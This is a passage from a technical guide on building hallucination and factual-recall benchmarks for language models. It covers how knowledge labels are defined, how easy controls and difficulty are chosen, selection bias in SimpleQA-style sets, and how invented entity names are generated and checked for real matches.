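| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| With the invitation added | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

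Much of the nine-in-ten drop in confabulations follows from the definition rather than from the invitation itself. The second version of the test keeps every condition of the first and adds more, so confabulation cannot rise, and a single uncertain response removes a question from that category.

Suppose a model says "I don't know" to only one in five of the prompts that invite it to, and its responses are independent. Over ten paraphrases, it would say so at least once on 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the questions, which matches the 89% fall from 0.36 to 0.04. If each paraphrase runs under all five decoding settings, each question has fifty such prompts, and a rate of about 4% would be enough to give the same result. Responses to similar prompts tend to agree, so the true rate is probably higher than these figures, but the labels alone are not enough to calculate it.

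The result shows that the models could express uncertainty about most of these questions, but they almost never did when instructed to give only an answer. The original questions still received confident false answers, and those answers were hallucinations even if the models would have responded differently to another prompt. To measure how well inviting uncertainty works, a builder should report the share of prompts inviting uncertainty that produced an admission of it, rather than the share of questions that produced at least one such admission.

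The few confabulations that remain after the invitation are harder to detect. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, the detectors missed 34% of confabulations under the answer-only instructions and 50% of those that remained after the invitation, although results varied widely between detectors.

They also tested whether the labels predict which errors other methods can correct. The methods received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels. Those based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. This is good evidence that the labels capture a real difference, because their definition doesn't guarantee that a method that never rewords the question will fail on confabulations.

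### Establishing knowledge first

Simhi and colleagues first establish that a model knows an answer and then look for prompts that make it fail.

For each question they collected six answers to the same prompt, which included three worked examples. One answer used greedy decoding and five used moderate randomness. If all six matched the reference answer, they counted the fact as known. If none did, they counted it as unknown. They dropped everything in between from the rest of the study. Llama 3.1 8B's results were typical:

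| | Six correct | One to five correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |

Very few questions fall in the middle column. If a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly on each of six independent tries, the question would land there 97% of the time. Evidently, a model's answer to a fixed prompt hardly varies at this level of randomness, so six answers to one prompt provide little more information than one. Paraphrases are more informative because they change the prompt. The model may well be able to answer a question in the last column correctly if it is worded differently.

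The researchers then asked the models the known questions again with different text in front. This text included requests for accuracy, imitations of a hesitant user, text resembling ordinary requests to an assistant, and a story full of typing errors about two students who only needed to pass a test. The models answered 3.7% to 13.9% of the known questions incorrectly. Even with the ordinary requests, they got 3.7% to 10.6% wrong. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the added text may not have caused every error.

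To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues steered the models' activations towards those that accompanied correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the labels, but part of it may arise because a model that usually answers a question correctly needs little steering to do so again. Where steering corrected errors on "unknown" facts, the model could have guessed luckily or known the answer even though the six tries missed it. The researchers acknowledge that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

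These errors on known facts resemble semantic illusions, but the two procedures select almost entirely different questions. Simhi and colleagues start from questions that the model always answers correctly under a standard prompt, while Kim and colleagues set aside any question that the model answers correctly at first. Conversely, the six-answer rule would count almost no semantic illusions with Gemma's median success rate of 17% as known. If the six tries were independent, all would succeed in about 2 of 100,000 cases and all would fail in 33%, so the rule would label a third of these questions unknown and discard nearly all the rest. A statement that a model "hallucinated despite knowing the answer" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the rule used to decide what the model knows.

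No threshold can remove this ambiguity, because knowledge in language models comes in degrees. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) made this point about two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It also used "confabulation" in another sense, for cases where a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while a probe of its activations gave an uncertain result. Results about "confabulation" from different papers may therefore concern different things.

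### Labelling entities instead of questions

Researchers who study activations often want to know whether a model recognises a person or a film, rather than whether it can answer one particular question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this with basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for attributes of each entity. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They checked answers with fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

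The paper describes the labels as a reasonable but imperfect separation, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but miss the attributes in the test. The threshold of two correct answers may also favour well-documented entities. If Wikidata lists ten attributes for one player and three for another, the model has more chances to reach the threshold for the first player.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the labels matched differences in the models' activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones, across all four types. Strengthening an "unknown entity" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a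 question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a "known entity" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise refused to discuss.

However, a model can recognise an entity without knowing the answer to a question about it. It may know a film's director and year but not who composed its music, and the entity label would still mark the film as known. When the researchers looked for a feature that separated correct from incorrect answers, the best one in an older Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732, well above chance but far from a clean separation. A question set that uses entity labels can support claims about whether a model is familiar with a subject, but claims about whether it knows a particular answer require testing that answer.

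| | Kim and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | A question the model first got wrong | A question | An entity |
| What varies between tries | Wording, instruction and decoding | Decoding | The attribute asked about |
| Counts as knowledge | One correct response | Six correct out of six | Two correct attributes |
| Counts as ignorance | No correct and no uncertain response | None correct out of six | No correct attribute |
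| Left out | Questions answered correctly at first | One to five correct | One correct attribute |

The right rule for deciding whether a model knows a fact depends on what the question set is meant to show. One correct response in many may be enough to suggest that rewording the question could fix an error, but it is poor evidence that the model knows the fact reliably. For a contrastive set, leaving out questions with mixed results gives cleaner groups, but makes them look easier to separate than questions in general. Builders can store the counts for each question, such as 5 correct, 2 uncertain and 23 wrong, along with the exact model version, so that anyone can apply a different threshold without running the model again.

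### Questions that have no reference answer

All three procedures compare responses with a reference answer, so they cannot test knowledge of a nonexistent entity. Under the re-elicitation rules, a question about Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder could be labeled a confabulation or expressed uncertainty, but never a semantic illusion. One hesitant response among hundreds could determine the label. The label would also add no information about the model's knowledge, because the builder already knows that there are no facts about the disorder to learn.

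When a question has a false premise about a real fact, the builder can run the test on the accompanying direct question, such as "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize?"

Repeated tries are still worthwhile for invented entities, but the useful result is the share of wordings on which the model abstains. A model that abstains on nine out of ten paraphrases of a question about an invented disorder behaves very differently from one that abstains on only one, but the re-elicitation test would label both as expressed uncertainty.

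## Choosing easy controls and setting the difficulty

A model that abstains on nine out of ten questions about an invented disorder may do so because the disorder is unfamiliar, or it may abstain that often on any topic. Easy factual controls, which are questions the model can certainly answer, distinguish these cases by exposing over-refusal.

Controls also expose faults in the test. If a large model fails to name the capital of France, the likely cause is a confusing prompt, a truncated response or a mistake by the judge model. In a contrastive set, the easy controls are meant to be questions the model knows the answer to, so every control whose answer it doesn't know weakens the contrast.

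### Selecting the controls

A builder can start with famous entities, which probably appear many times in every model's training data, and ask for one stable fact about each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) set out useful criteria for SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in a long-running television series has to name the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) excludes yes-or-no questions from FACTS Parametric, its test of factual recall, because a model can guess the answers.

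Fame makes it likely that a model knows a fact but doesn't prove it. The builder should therefore put the candidates to every model in the test and keep those that all of them answer correctly several times. Suppose that a model knows 60% of the candidates and always answers them correctly. It guesses on the other 40%, and a quarter of its guesses are right. If one correct answer is enough to qualify, the "known" group contains:

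- Questions the model knows: 0.60
- Lucky guesses: 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10
- Share of lucky guesses in the group: 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%

If the model has to answer correctly three times out of three, far fewer guesses get through:

- Questions the model knows: 0.60
- Lucky guesses: 0.40 × 0.25³ = 0.00625
- Share of lucky guesses in the group: 0.00625 / 0.60625, or about 1%

This calculation assumes that the guesses are independent. Since answers to a fixed prompt hardly vary, the three tries should use different wordings. Even rewording doesn't help if the model has a favourite answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the question set PopQA, found that models asked for something's colour often answered "red", and that a person's name can give away their nationality. A model that always answers "red" will pass all three tries on every red object, so questions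 with many possible answers, such as who wrote a book, make better controls.

A different problem is that cautious models may decline to answer many questions. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports results on a revised version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models to give their best guess and telling them that mistakes would not be penalised. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

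If a builder selects controls by asking the bare questions, a cautious model will decline some that it could have answered, and the builder will discard questions that would have exposed over-refusal. Selecting with an instruction to guess, and then testing with an ordinary prompt, keeps those questions in the set. The instruction also produces more lucky answers, so repeated tries matter more.

The results should also come from fresh responses, because every model has a perfect score on the responses used for selection. The builder discarded every question that any model failed, so the controls also cannot be used to compare how much the models know.

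### Famous against invented

If a question set contains only easy controls and invented entities, every real entity in it is also famous. A probe that separates the two groups may then be measuring how familiar an entity is rather than whether it exists.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. The researchers asked the model 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

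One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, separated them equally well. It also separated common real entities from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. All of those entities exist, so the head must be sensitive to something other than existence. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the signal varies by degree with how much information the model has about an entity.

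They offer this as evidence that the detectors don't rely only on the surface of the prompt, since the two groups of real entities had similar wording. The argument is fair, but it also means that a perfect AUROC on famous against invented entities is no evidence of a separate signal for whether an entity exists. Some of the difference is present before the model does any processing. The length of the input vector representing the name was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly.

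### A ladder of difficulty

The remedy is to add groups between the famous and the obviously invented. Galeone and colleagues did this in a second set of 115 questions, which they used to test a steering method. The method rotated a direction for detecting invented entities 15° towards one that promotes refusal words.

| Group | Example | Questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
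| Obviously invented | What is the capital of Karvistan? | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausibly invented | Who signed the Treaty of Valmora? | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Easy real | What is the capital of France? | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real | What is the capital of Nauru? | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but invented-sounding | What is the capital of Vanuatu? | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

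Gemma refused far fewer questions in the harder set, so testing it only on the easy set would have greatly overestimated how often it rejects inventions. In an earlier experiment with 20 hand-picked invented entities, it refused 60% of the questions without steering and 90% with it. In the table, the unsteered model refused only 12 of the 30 questions about obviously invented things and 4 of the 30 about plausible ones.

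The Vanuatu questions test for the opposite mistake, rejecting a real thing because its name sounds made up. Gemma failed four of the ten, presumably by answering incorrectly rather than refusing, since Galeone and colleagues counted no false refusals without steering. With only ten questions, a 95% confidence interval for the share correct runs from about 31% to 83%, too wide to support any conclusion about such names in general.

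The "obscure" group was not obscure for Gemma, which answered all 20 questions correctly before steering. The only false refusal after steering concerned Hieronymus Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, a very famous painting. The Nauru question also lacks a single clear answer, because Nauru has no official capital. Galeone and colleagues assigned the groups before the experiment, based on the structure of the questions. This kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results, but it also left the obscure group without any facts that Gemma got wrong.

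Obscure facts that the model doesn't know are the most useful ones for interpreting a probe. A builder can find them by testing many obscure facts on the model and sorting them by its answers. The set then allows three comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Famous known fact and obscure known fact | Existence and knowledge | Fame |
| Obscure known fact and obscure unknown fact | Existence and, roughly, fame | Knowledge |
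| Obscure unknown fact and plausible invention | Lack of knowledge | Existence |

If a probe gives similar scores to invented facts and to real but obscure facts the model doesn't know, it is tracking familiarity or knowledge. If it scores the obscure facts like famous ones, it may be tracking whether the facts are real. But a model has no more information about a real village it has never encountered than about an invented one. When a probe separates the two, the model may have learned a little about the real village in training, or the invented name may look different from real names.

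### Fame as a measure of difficulty

To place real questions on the ladder, a builder needs some measure of how hard they are. The easiest one to get is the fame of the entity in the question. PopQA, now mainly of historical interest, contains about 14,000 questions, made by sampling facts of 16 types from Wikidata and inserting the names into fixed templates. It measures fame by monthly views of the entity's Wikipedia page, because counting every mention in the training data takes a lot of work and is often impossible.

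Models generally answered more accurately when the entity was more popular. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model in the study and 0.1 for a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Greater size made little difference on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, where the same GPT-3 model answered 19% correctly and GPT-Neo 6B answered 15%.

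With a correlation of 0.4, page views are useful for spreading questions across a range of difficulty but are a poor guide to the difficulty of any one question. A film's page views, for example, measure its fame rather than how often people write about its composer. Page views also give a question the same difficulty for every model. Low page views don't guarantee a hard question either. Accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high at every level of popularity, apparently because the names gave the answers away.

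### Adjusting the score for difficulty

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, combine fame with the difficulty of the fact. Their benchmark picks entities at random from Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. Because each run has different questions, one run may be harder than another. Their estimate of difficulty is:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

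Here Q is the average complexity of the three facts, and P is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1. Popularity combines seven statistics, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and links to other entities, and is adjusted for the type of entity. The number α controls how steeply difficulty rises as Q increases relative to P. With α = 4, a complexity of 0.7 and a popularity of 0.2 give a difficulty of 0.88, while a complexity of 0.3 and a popularity of 0.9 give 0.08.

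The benchmark then adjusts the accuracy of a whole run:

weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this run / average difficulty of all runs)

A model that scores 45% on a run that is 10% harder than average therefore receives 49.5%.

Robertson and colleagues set the weights using results from 34 models and checked them on questions they had held back. The rank correlation between estimated difficulty and the models' scores was −0.403, so there was only a loose tendency for scores to fall as estimated difficulty rose. Across ten runs per model, the adjustment reduced the average standard deviation only slightly, from 2.57 percentage points to 2.45. Each run has 150 random questions, which probably evens out most differences in difficulty before any adjustment. An estimate like this is more useful for grouping questions by difficulty than for correcting a total score.

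Anyone who reuses the formula should check whether a higher Q means more or less complexity. Robertson and colleagues derive Q from the average scores on questions that contain each type of fact. A high average means an easy fact, so the scale needs reversing before it can represent complexity, but their description doesn't mention a reversal.

Weighted accuracy also combines knowledge and caution in one score. A response can earn up to three points, one for each fact, and an abstention earns one. A model that abstained on every question would score about 33%, higher than Llama 3.1 8B (28.9%) and Gemma 2 9B (19.5%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 29.5% and abstained on 55.9% of the questions. Those abstentions contributed 18.6 percentage points before the adjustment for difficulty.

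### Estimating difficulty from the models' answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates difficulty from the answers themselves. The idea is that strong test-takers should get hard questions right more often than weak ones do, so the pattern of answers reveals both how strong each test-taker is and how hard each question is. With language models as the test-takers, the usual formula is:

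P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose one model's ability is half a unit above a question's difficulty and another's is half a unit below. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a question with a discrimination of about 2.45. On that question, the first model would have a 77% chance of success and the second a 23% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, their chances would be 56% and 44%, so the results would be weak evidence of which model was better.

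The simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that every question has the same discrimination. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used it to estimate difficulty from the answers of many language models. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, which is strong evidence against that assumption. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many such questions had wrong labels.

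The method needs many test-takers. Exams for people often have thousands, but a benchmark may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. Researchers compensate by assuming that extreme values are unlikely, which pulls the estimates towards the middle. A builder with three models cannot usefully fit the formula and would do better to record how often each model answers each question correctly.

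A single ability score also ignores differences in what models have learned. A model that is weaker overall may still know who played the flute on *Living in the Material World*. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model and each question a position in a shared space. The distance between a model and a question changes the predicted chance of a correct answer, so a question can be especially hard for one model.

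The main problem with using the formula for a hallucination set is that it allows only right and wrong answers. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, a model that abstains when unsure appears less able than one that guesses, even if both can recall the same facts. Fitting the formula to answerable questions, with the models told to guess, gives a better estimate of how hard the facts are to recall. Questions about invented things should be handled separately, because the correct response to them is to abstain.

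### Keeping the questions that models fail

Builders who want a hard set often skip these estimates and keep the questions that existing models get wrong. Wei and colleagues did this for SimpleQA. The question writers marked responses from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and could keep a question only if at least one response was incorrect. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one was GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier.

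This rule is less strict than requiring every model to fail, but it still raises the measured error. Imagine a pool in which half the questions are easy for GPT-4, with a 5% chance of a wrong answer, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. The average error is 32.5%. If the four responses are independent, the rule keeps:

- Easy questions: 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%
- Hard questions: 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%

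Hard questions now make up 84% of the set, and the model's error on fresh responses is about 51%, even though its knowledge has not changed.

A model from another company could also have an error rate of 32.5% on the pool but get different questions wrong. If its errors are spread evenly across the questions that are easy and hard for GPT-4, its error rate on the selected questions is still 32.5%. It appears far more accurate than GPT-4 only because nobody used its failures to choose the questions. Real models share many gaps in their knowledge, so the advantage is usually smaller.

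SimpleQA's rule also favours questions that GPT-4 answers incorrectly over questions it doesn't answer. If all four responses were "I don't know", the writer had to discard the question, because none of them was incorrect.

Wei and colleagues tested Claude models to check whether the set was hard only for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the set was hard for both. Ruling out a smaller bias would require comparing the models on the questions before selection. Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 38.0%. Selection may have contributed to that difference, but Claude also left 35% of the questions unattempted, compared with only 1% for GPT-4o.

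The revised set, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), shows the effect on the error rate more directly. After removing duplicates and faulty questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues had 1,073 questions. They then dropped 73 that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, which left 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, but it is close to plain accuracy here because Gemini attempted almost every question. If Gemini had known the answers to all 73 dropped questions, its score would have fallen to about 55.4.

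Haas and colleagues had also favoured questions that all three models failed at earlier stages. On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and two models related to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Selection would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the set's topics and reference answers had also changed.

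For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule but selected questions with different models from the ones they compared. They kept only questions that none of five open-weight models answered correctly, and then ranked proprietary models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76.4%, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. Using separate models for selection prevents the most direct form of bias. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also in the ranking, supplied the provisional answers using search, and the researchers kept only questions for which it found support on Wikipedia. Human annotators checked those answers but could not restore questions that had already been discarded.

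A builder who chooses questions because models get them wrong should use models that won't be in the comparison, name those models, and record how many candidate questions they rejected. The builder can then test a random sample of the rejected questions to estimate the error rate for the whole pool. A 50% error rate on the selected questions alone doesn't show how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

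### SimpleQA scores in 2026

In 2024, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA correctly. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, listed scores of 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 51.3% for GPT-5 and 28.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode. Older questions can therefore still distinguish between models, although these figures don't include models released since February.

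Other published scores are harder to interpret. In May 2026, LLM Stats, another site that collects results, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 97.1%. Model developers supplied all 44 scores on its list, and the site had verified none of them. A closely related DeepSeek model scored 28.0% on Wizwand's list, so the 97.1% probably comes from a test with web search. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools get close to a perfect score on SimpleQA Verified, which no longer measures parametric knowledge when those tools are used.

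The instruction given to the model also affects its score. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess on SimpleQA Verified and withdrew its earlier scores. The new scores compare models' recall more fairly, because a cautious model no longer loses points by abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly. But because models now almost never abstain, the scores don't measure whether a model would abstain, when allowed to, on questions it can't answer.

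## Inventing things that do not exist, and checking that they do not

A question about an invented disease needs no reference answer. Any symptom, discoverer or date that a model supplies is made up, so the tester only has to decide whether the model supplied one. To score a question about a real flautist, the tester has to find the correct answer, check it and keep it up to date. A program can also turn a list of real names into thousands of invented ones, so questions about invented things take little work to produce.

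Counting some errors still takes reference material, because a model can decline to describe the invented thing and still make false claims about real ones. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from *PhantomBench* and found that 23 of them made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

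The builder also has to be sure that the invented thing doesn't exist. If its name turns out to fit something real, the test will count a correct answer as a hallucination.

### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen start from real names in 17 categories, among them medical terms, legal terms, festivals, elections and natural disasters. They treat terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", differently from entities, which are unique things such as a particular conference. The procedure runs as follows:

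1. To make new words, split real words at common prefixes and suffixes, then join the front of one to the back of another. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule".
2. To make a new term, take a real one of up to four words and replace its first or last half with words from a pool of real and blended words. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".
3. To make a new entity, find two- and three-word sequences that recur within a category, such as "Methods in" among conferences or "Battle for" among historical events. Attach a rarer word or phrase from the same category, which gives "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".
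4. Search for each name in Dolma v1.7, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. Try four casings: as generated, all capitals, a capital on every word, and all lower case. Discard any name with even one exact match.
5. Put the remaining names into prompts that ask whether the thing exists, what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where.

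The resulting set contains 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are terms and 25,510 are entities. The entity count is the sum of the categories in Jung and Gonen's table. Their text gives 25,890, which doesn't agree with the total. A single source of medical terms, MeDAL, supplied the material for 28,347 of the names, or 45% of the set.

Six open-weight models answered questions about every name. The table gives hallucination rates as a percentage of all questions of each kind. The rates are based on labels from a judge model, which Jung and Gonen validated against four human annotators.

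| | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

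Gemma 3 raises the averages in the bottom row considerably. Without it, they are 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning. Each figure also gives the 17 categories equal weight, so 302 names built from one short list of medical words count as much as the 28,347 from MeDAL.

All six models did worse when asked what a nonexistent term meant, which assumes that it exists, than when asked directly whether it existed. The gap was wider in some models that Jung and Gonen tested on a sample of about 1,000 terms. At a low level of reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4.1% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 54.8%. At a medium level, it explained the meaning of 41.0%. But it ran out of space before giving a final answer to 20% of the medium-level questions about meaning, and Jung and Gonen left those out of the rate, so the missing answers may account for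 part of the improvement.

Training in a specialist field did not reliably reduce hallucination. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. But BioMistral 7B hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did a legal model, SaulLM 7B, on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

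### What an exact search misses

The search in step 4 shows only that a particular string of words does not appear in Dolma. Two of the names Jung and Gonen give as examples nevertheless describe something real, or come close to it.

One of the benchmark's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug against parasitic worms, and dealers often mix it into cocaine. It can severely injure the skin, causing purple patches and dead tissue, often on the ears. Doctors usually call this vasculitis, because the blood vessels are inflamed, so "levamisole dermatitis" is not the standard name. But dermatitis means inflammation of the skin, so a model that explained the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole would be close to the truth. The benchmark would still count that answer as a hallucination unless the model also expressed doubt.

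The other example, "Ava Tropical depression", is a clearer mistake. Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018, and a Hurricane Ava formed in the eastern Pacific in 1973. A tropical depression is the weak early stage of such a storm, so a model that answers "Madagascar, January 2018" has identified a real storm. Dolma includes text up to 2023, which is recent enough to cover both storms. The program had put the name before "Tropical depression", an order hardly anyone uses, and the exact search found nothing.

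The four casings also leave a gap. When the program generates a term in lower case, they cover "levamisole dermatitis", "Levamisole Dermatitis" and "LEVAMISOLE DERMATITIS", but not "Levamisole dermatitis", which is how the phrase would look at the start of a sentence or as the title of an encyclopedia article.

The risk is greatest for names made of meaningful parts. Jung and Gonen tested six models on two medical categories that differ in this way. One combines disease names, as in "hemophilia lymphoma". The examples from the other are single blended words such as "Clutterine". When asked for the meaning, the models hallucinated on an average of 47% of the names in the first category and 22% in the second, and no model had a higher rate on the second. Compounds may be more convincing, but some of the responses counted as hallucinations may have been fair readings of the words.

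Even a few real names among the invented ones can distort a low hallucination rate. Suppose 3% of the names are real and a model answers every question about them. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 7.3% would then include 3 percentage points of answers wrongly marked as hallucinations, and its rate on the invented names would be 4.3 / 97, or about 4.4%. The same error would barely change Gemma 3's rate of 73.3%.

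### Checking that a name is free

Jung and Gonen acknowledge that their set may contain real things that Dolma missed or that people named after 2023. They suggest web search as an alternative for smaller sets. The two methods fail in different ways:

| | Search of a fixed corpus | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Practical for tens of thousands of names | Practical for hundreds or a few thousand |
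| Repeatability | The same result every time | Results change with the date and the search engine |
| Spelling and word order | Exact matches only | Usually finds variants |
| Recent events | Nothing after the corpus ends | Up to date |
| Typical error | Passes a real thing as invented | Returns loosely related pages, which somebody has to read |

A corpus search is a good first filter, and a web search suits the names that pass it. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked for near matches as well as exact ones in *SyntHal*, a set of 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, stars and other things. They looked up each name among Wikipedia's titles, ran a quoted search of Wikipedia's text, and searched the labels and aliases in Wikidata. They also removed accents and punctuation and flagged any name nearly the same as a real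 one. Five questions failed, all about superheroes. Captain Lake and Captain Lara already existed, and Captain Kasi (used in two questions) and Captain Sali were too close to Captain Käsig and Captain Salim.

Their test for near spellings requires a similarity of at least 0.93. A common formula for such a score is:

similarity = 2 × matching letters / total letters in both names

"Captainkasi" has 11 letters and "captainkasig" has 12, so they score 22/23, or 0.96. But two names of equal length that differ in one letter score at least 0.93 only if each has 15 or more letters. An invented drug name that differs by one letter from a real ten-letter name scores 0.90 and passes as new. For short names, a builder can instead flag any invented name within one or two letters of a real one.

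An invented person's name may also belong to real people. One of Lu and colleagues' printed examples asks who Emily Brown's father is, but many real women have that name. The question is therefore ambiguous rather than about somebody who doesn't exist, though a model that names a father has still made him up. The model may also invent things about a private person who has the name. Jung and Gonen left personal names out of one of their sources for privacy reasons. A builder who needs invented people can add a role and a place to each name, then check that nobody on record fits the whole description.

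The following procedure covers these faults:

1. Search a large corpus for the name in every casing, including sentence case, with and without accents, hyphens and plural endings.
2. Search the web for the parts of the name in any order, and ask whether the description fits something real. "Levamisole" with "skin" and "Ava" with "cyclone" both turn up real things.
3. Compare the name with close spellings in a specialist list, such as a register of medicines or an index of place names.
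4. Translate any meaningful words into the languages most likely to matter, and search again. Someone who invents a novel called *The Foam of Days* has translated the title of Boris Vian's *L'Écume des jours*.
5. Search for events after the corpus date, record the day of the search and repeat it before each later use. Weather agencies publish lists of storm names in advance, so an invented hurricane may become a real one next season.
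6. Label each name "real", "no trace found" or "doubtful", and keep only those with no trace.

Nobody can do all of this by hand for 62,411 names, but a builder can check a random sample. If none of 300 sampled names turns out to be real, the share of real things in the whole set is probably below 1%, because the usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number checked. If the sample does contain real things, the builder can tell from the type of mistake which step to automate for the rest.

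### Names that give themselves away

A name can also be so garbled that a model rejects it for that reason alone, which is little evidence of whether the model would notice a gap in its knowledge. Recombining parts at random produced "Hama Battle of Fort", "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" and "Bundesvision Song Contest Twin Peaks". Galeone and colleagues' Gemma model refused obviously invented things far more often than plausible ones.

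Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for specificity, meaning that a name refers to something definite rather than generic. For comparison, the raters also scored 10 terms and 12 entities that are real but rare.

| | Invented | Real but rare |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 |
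| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 |
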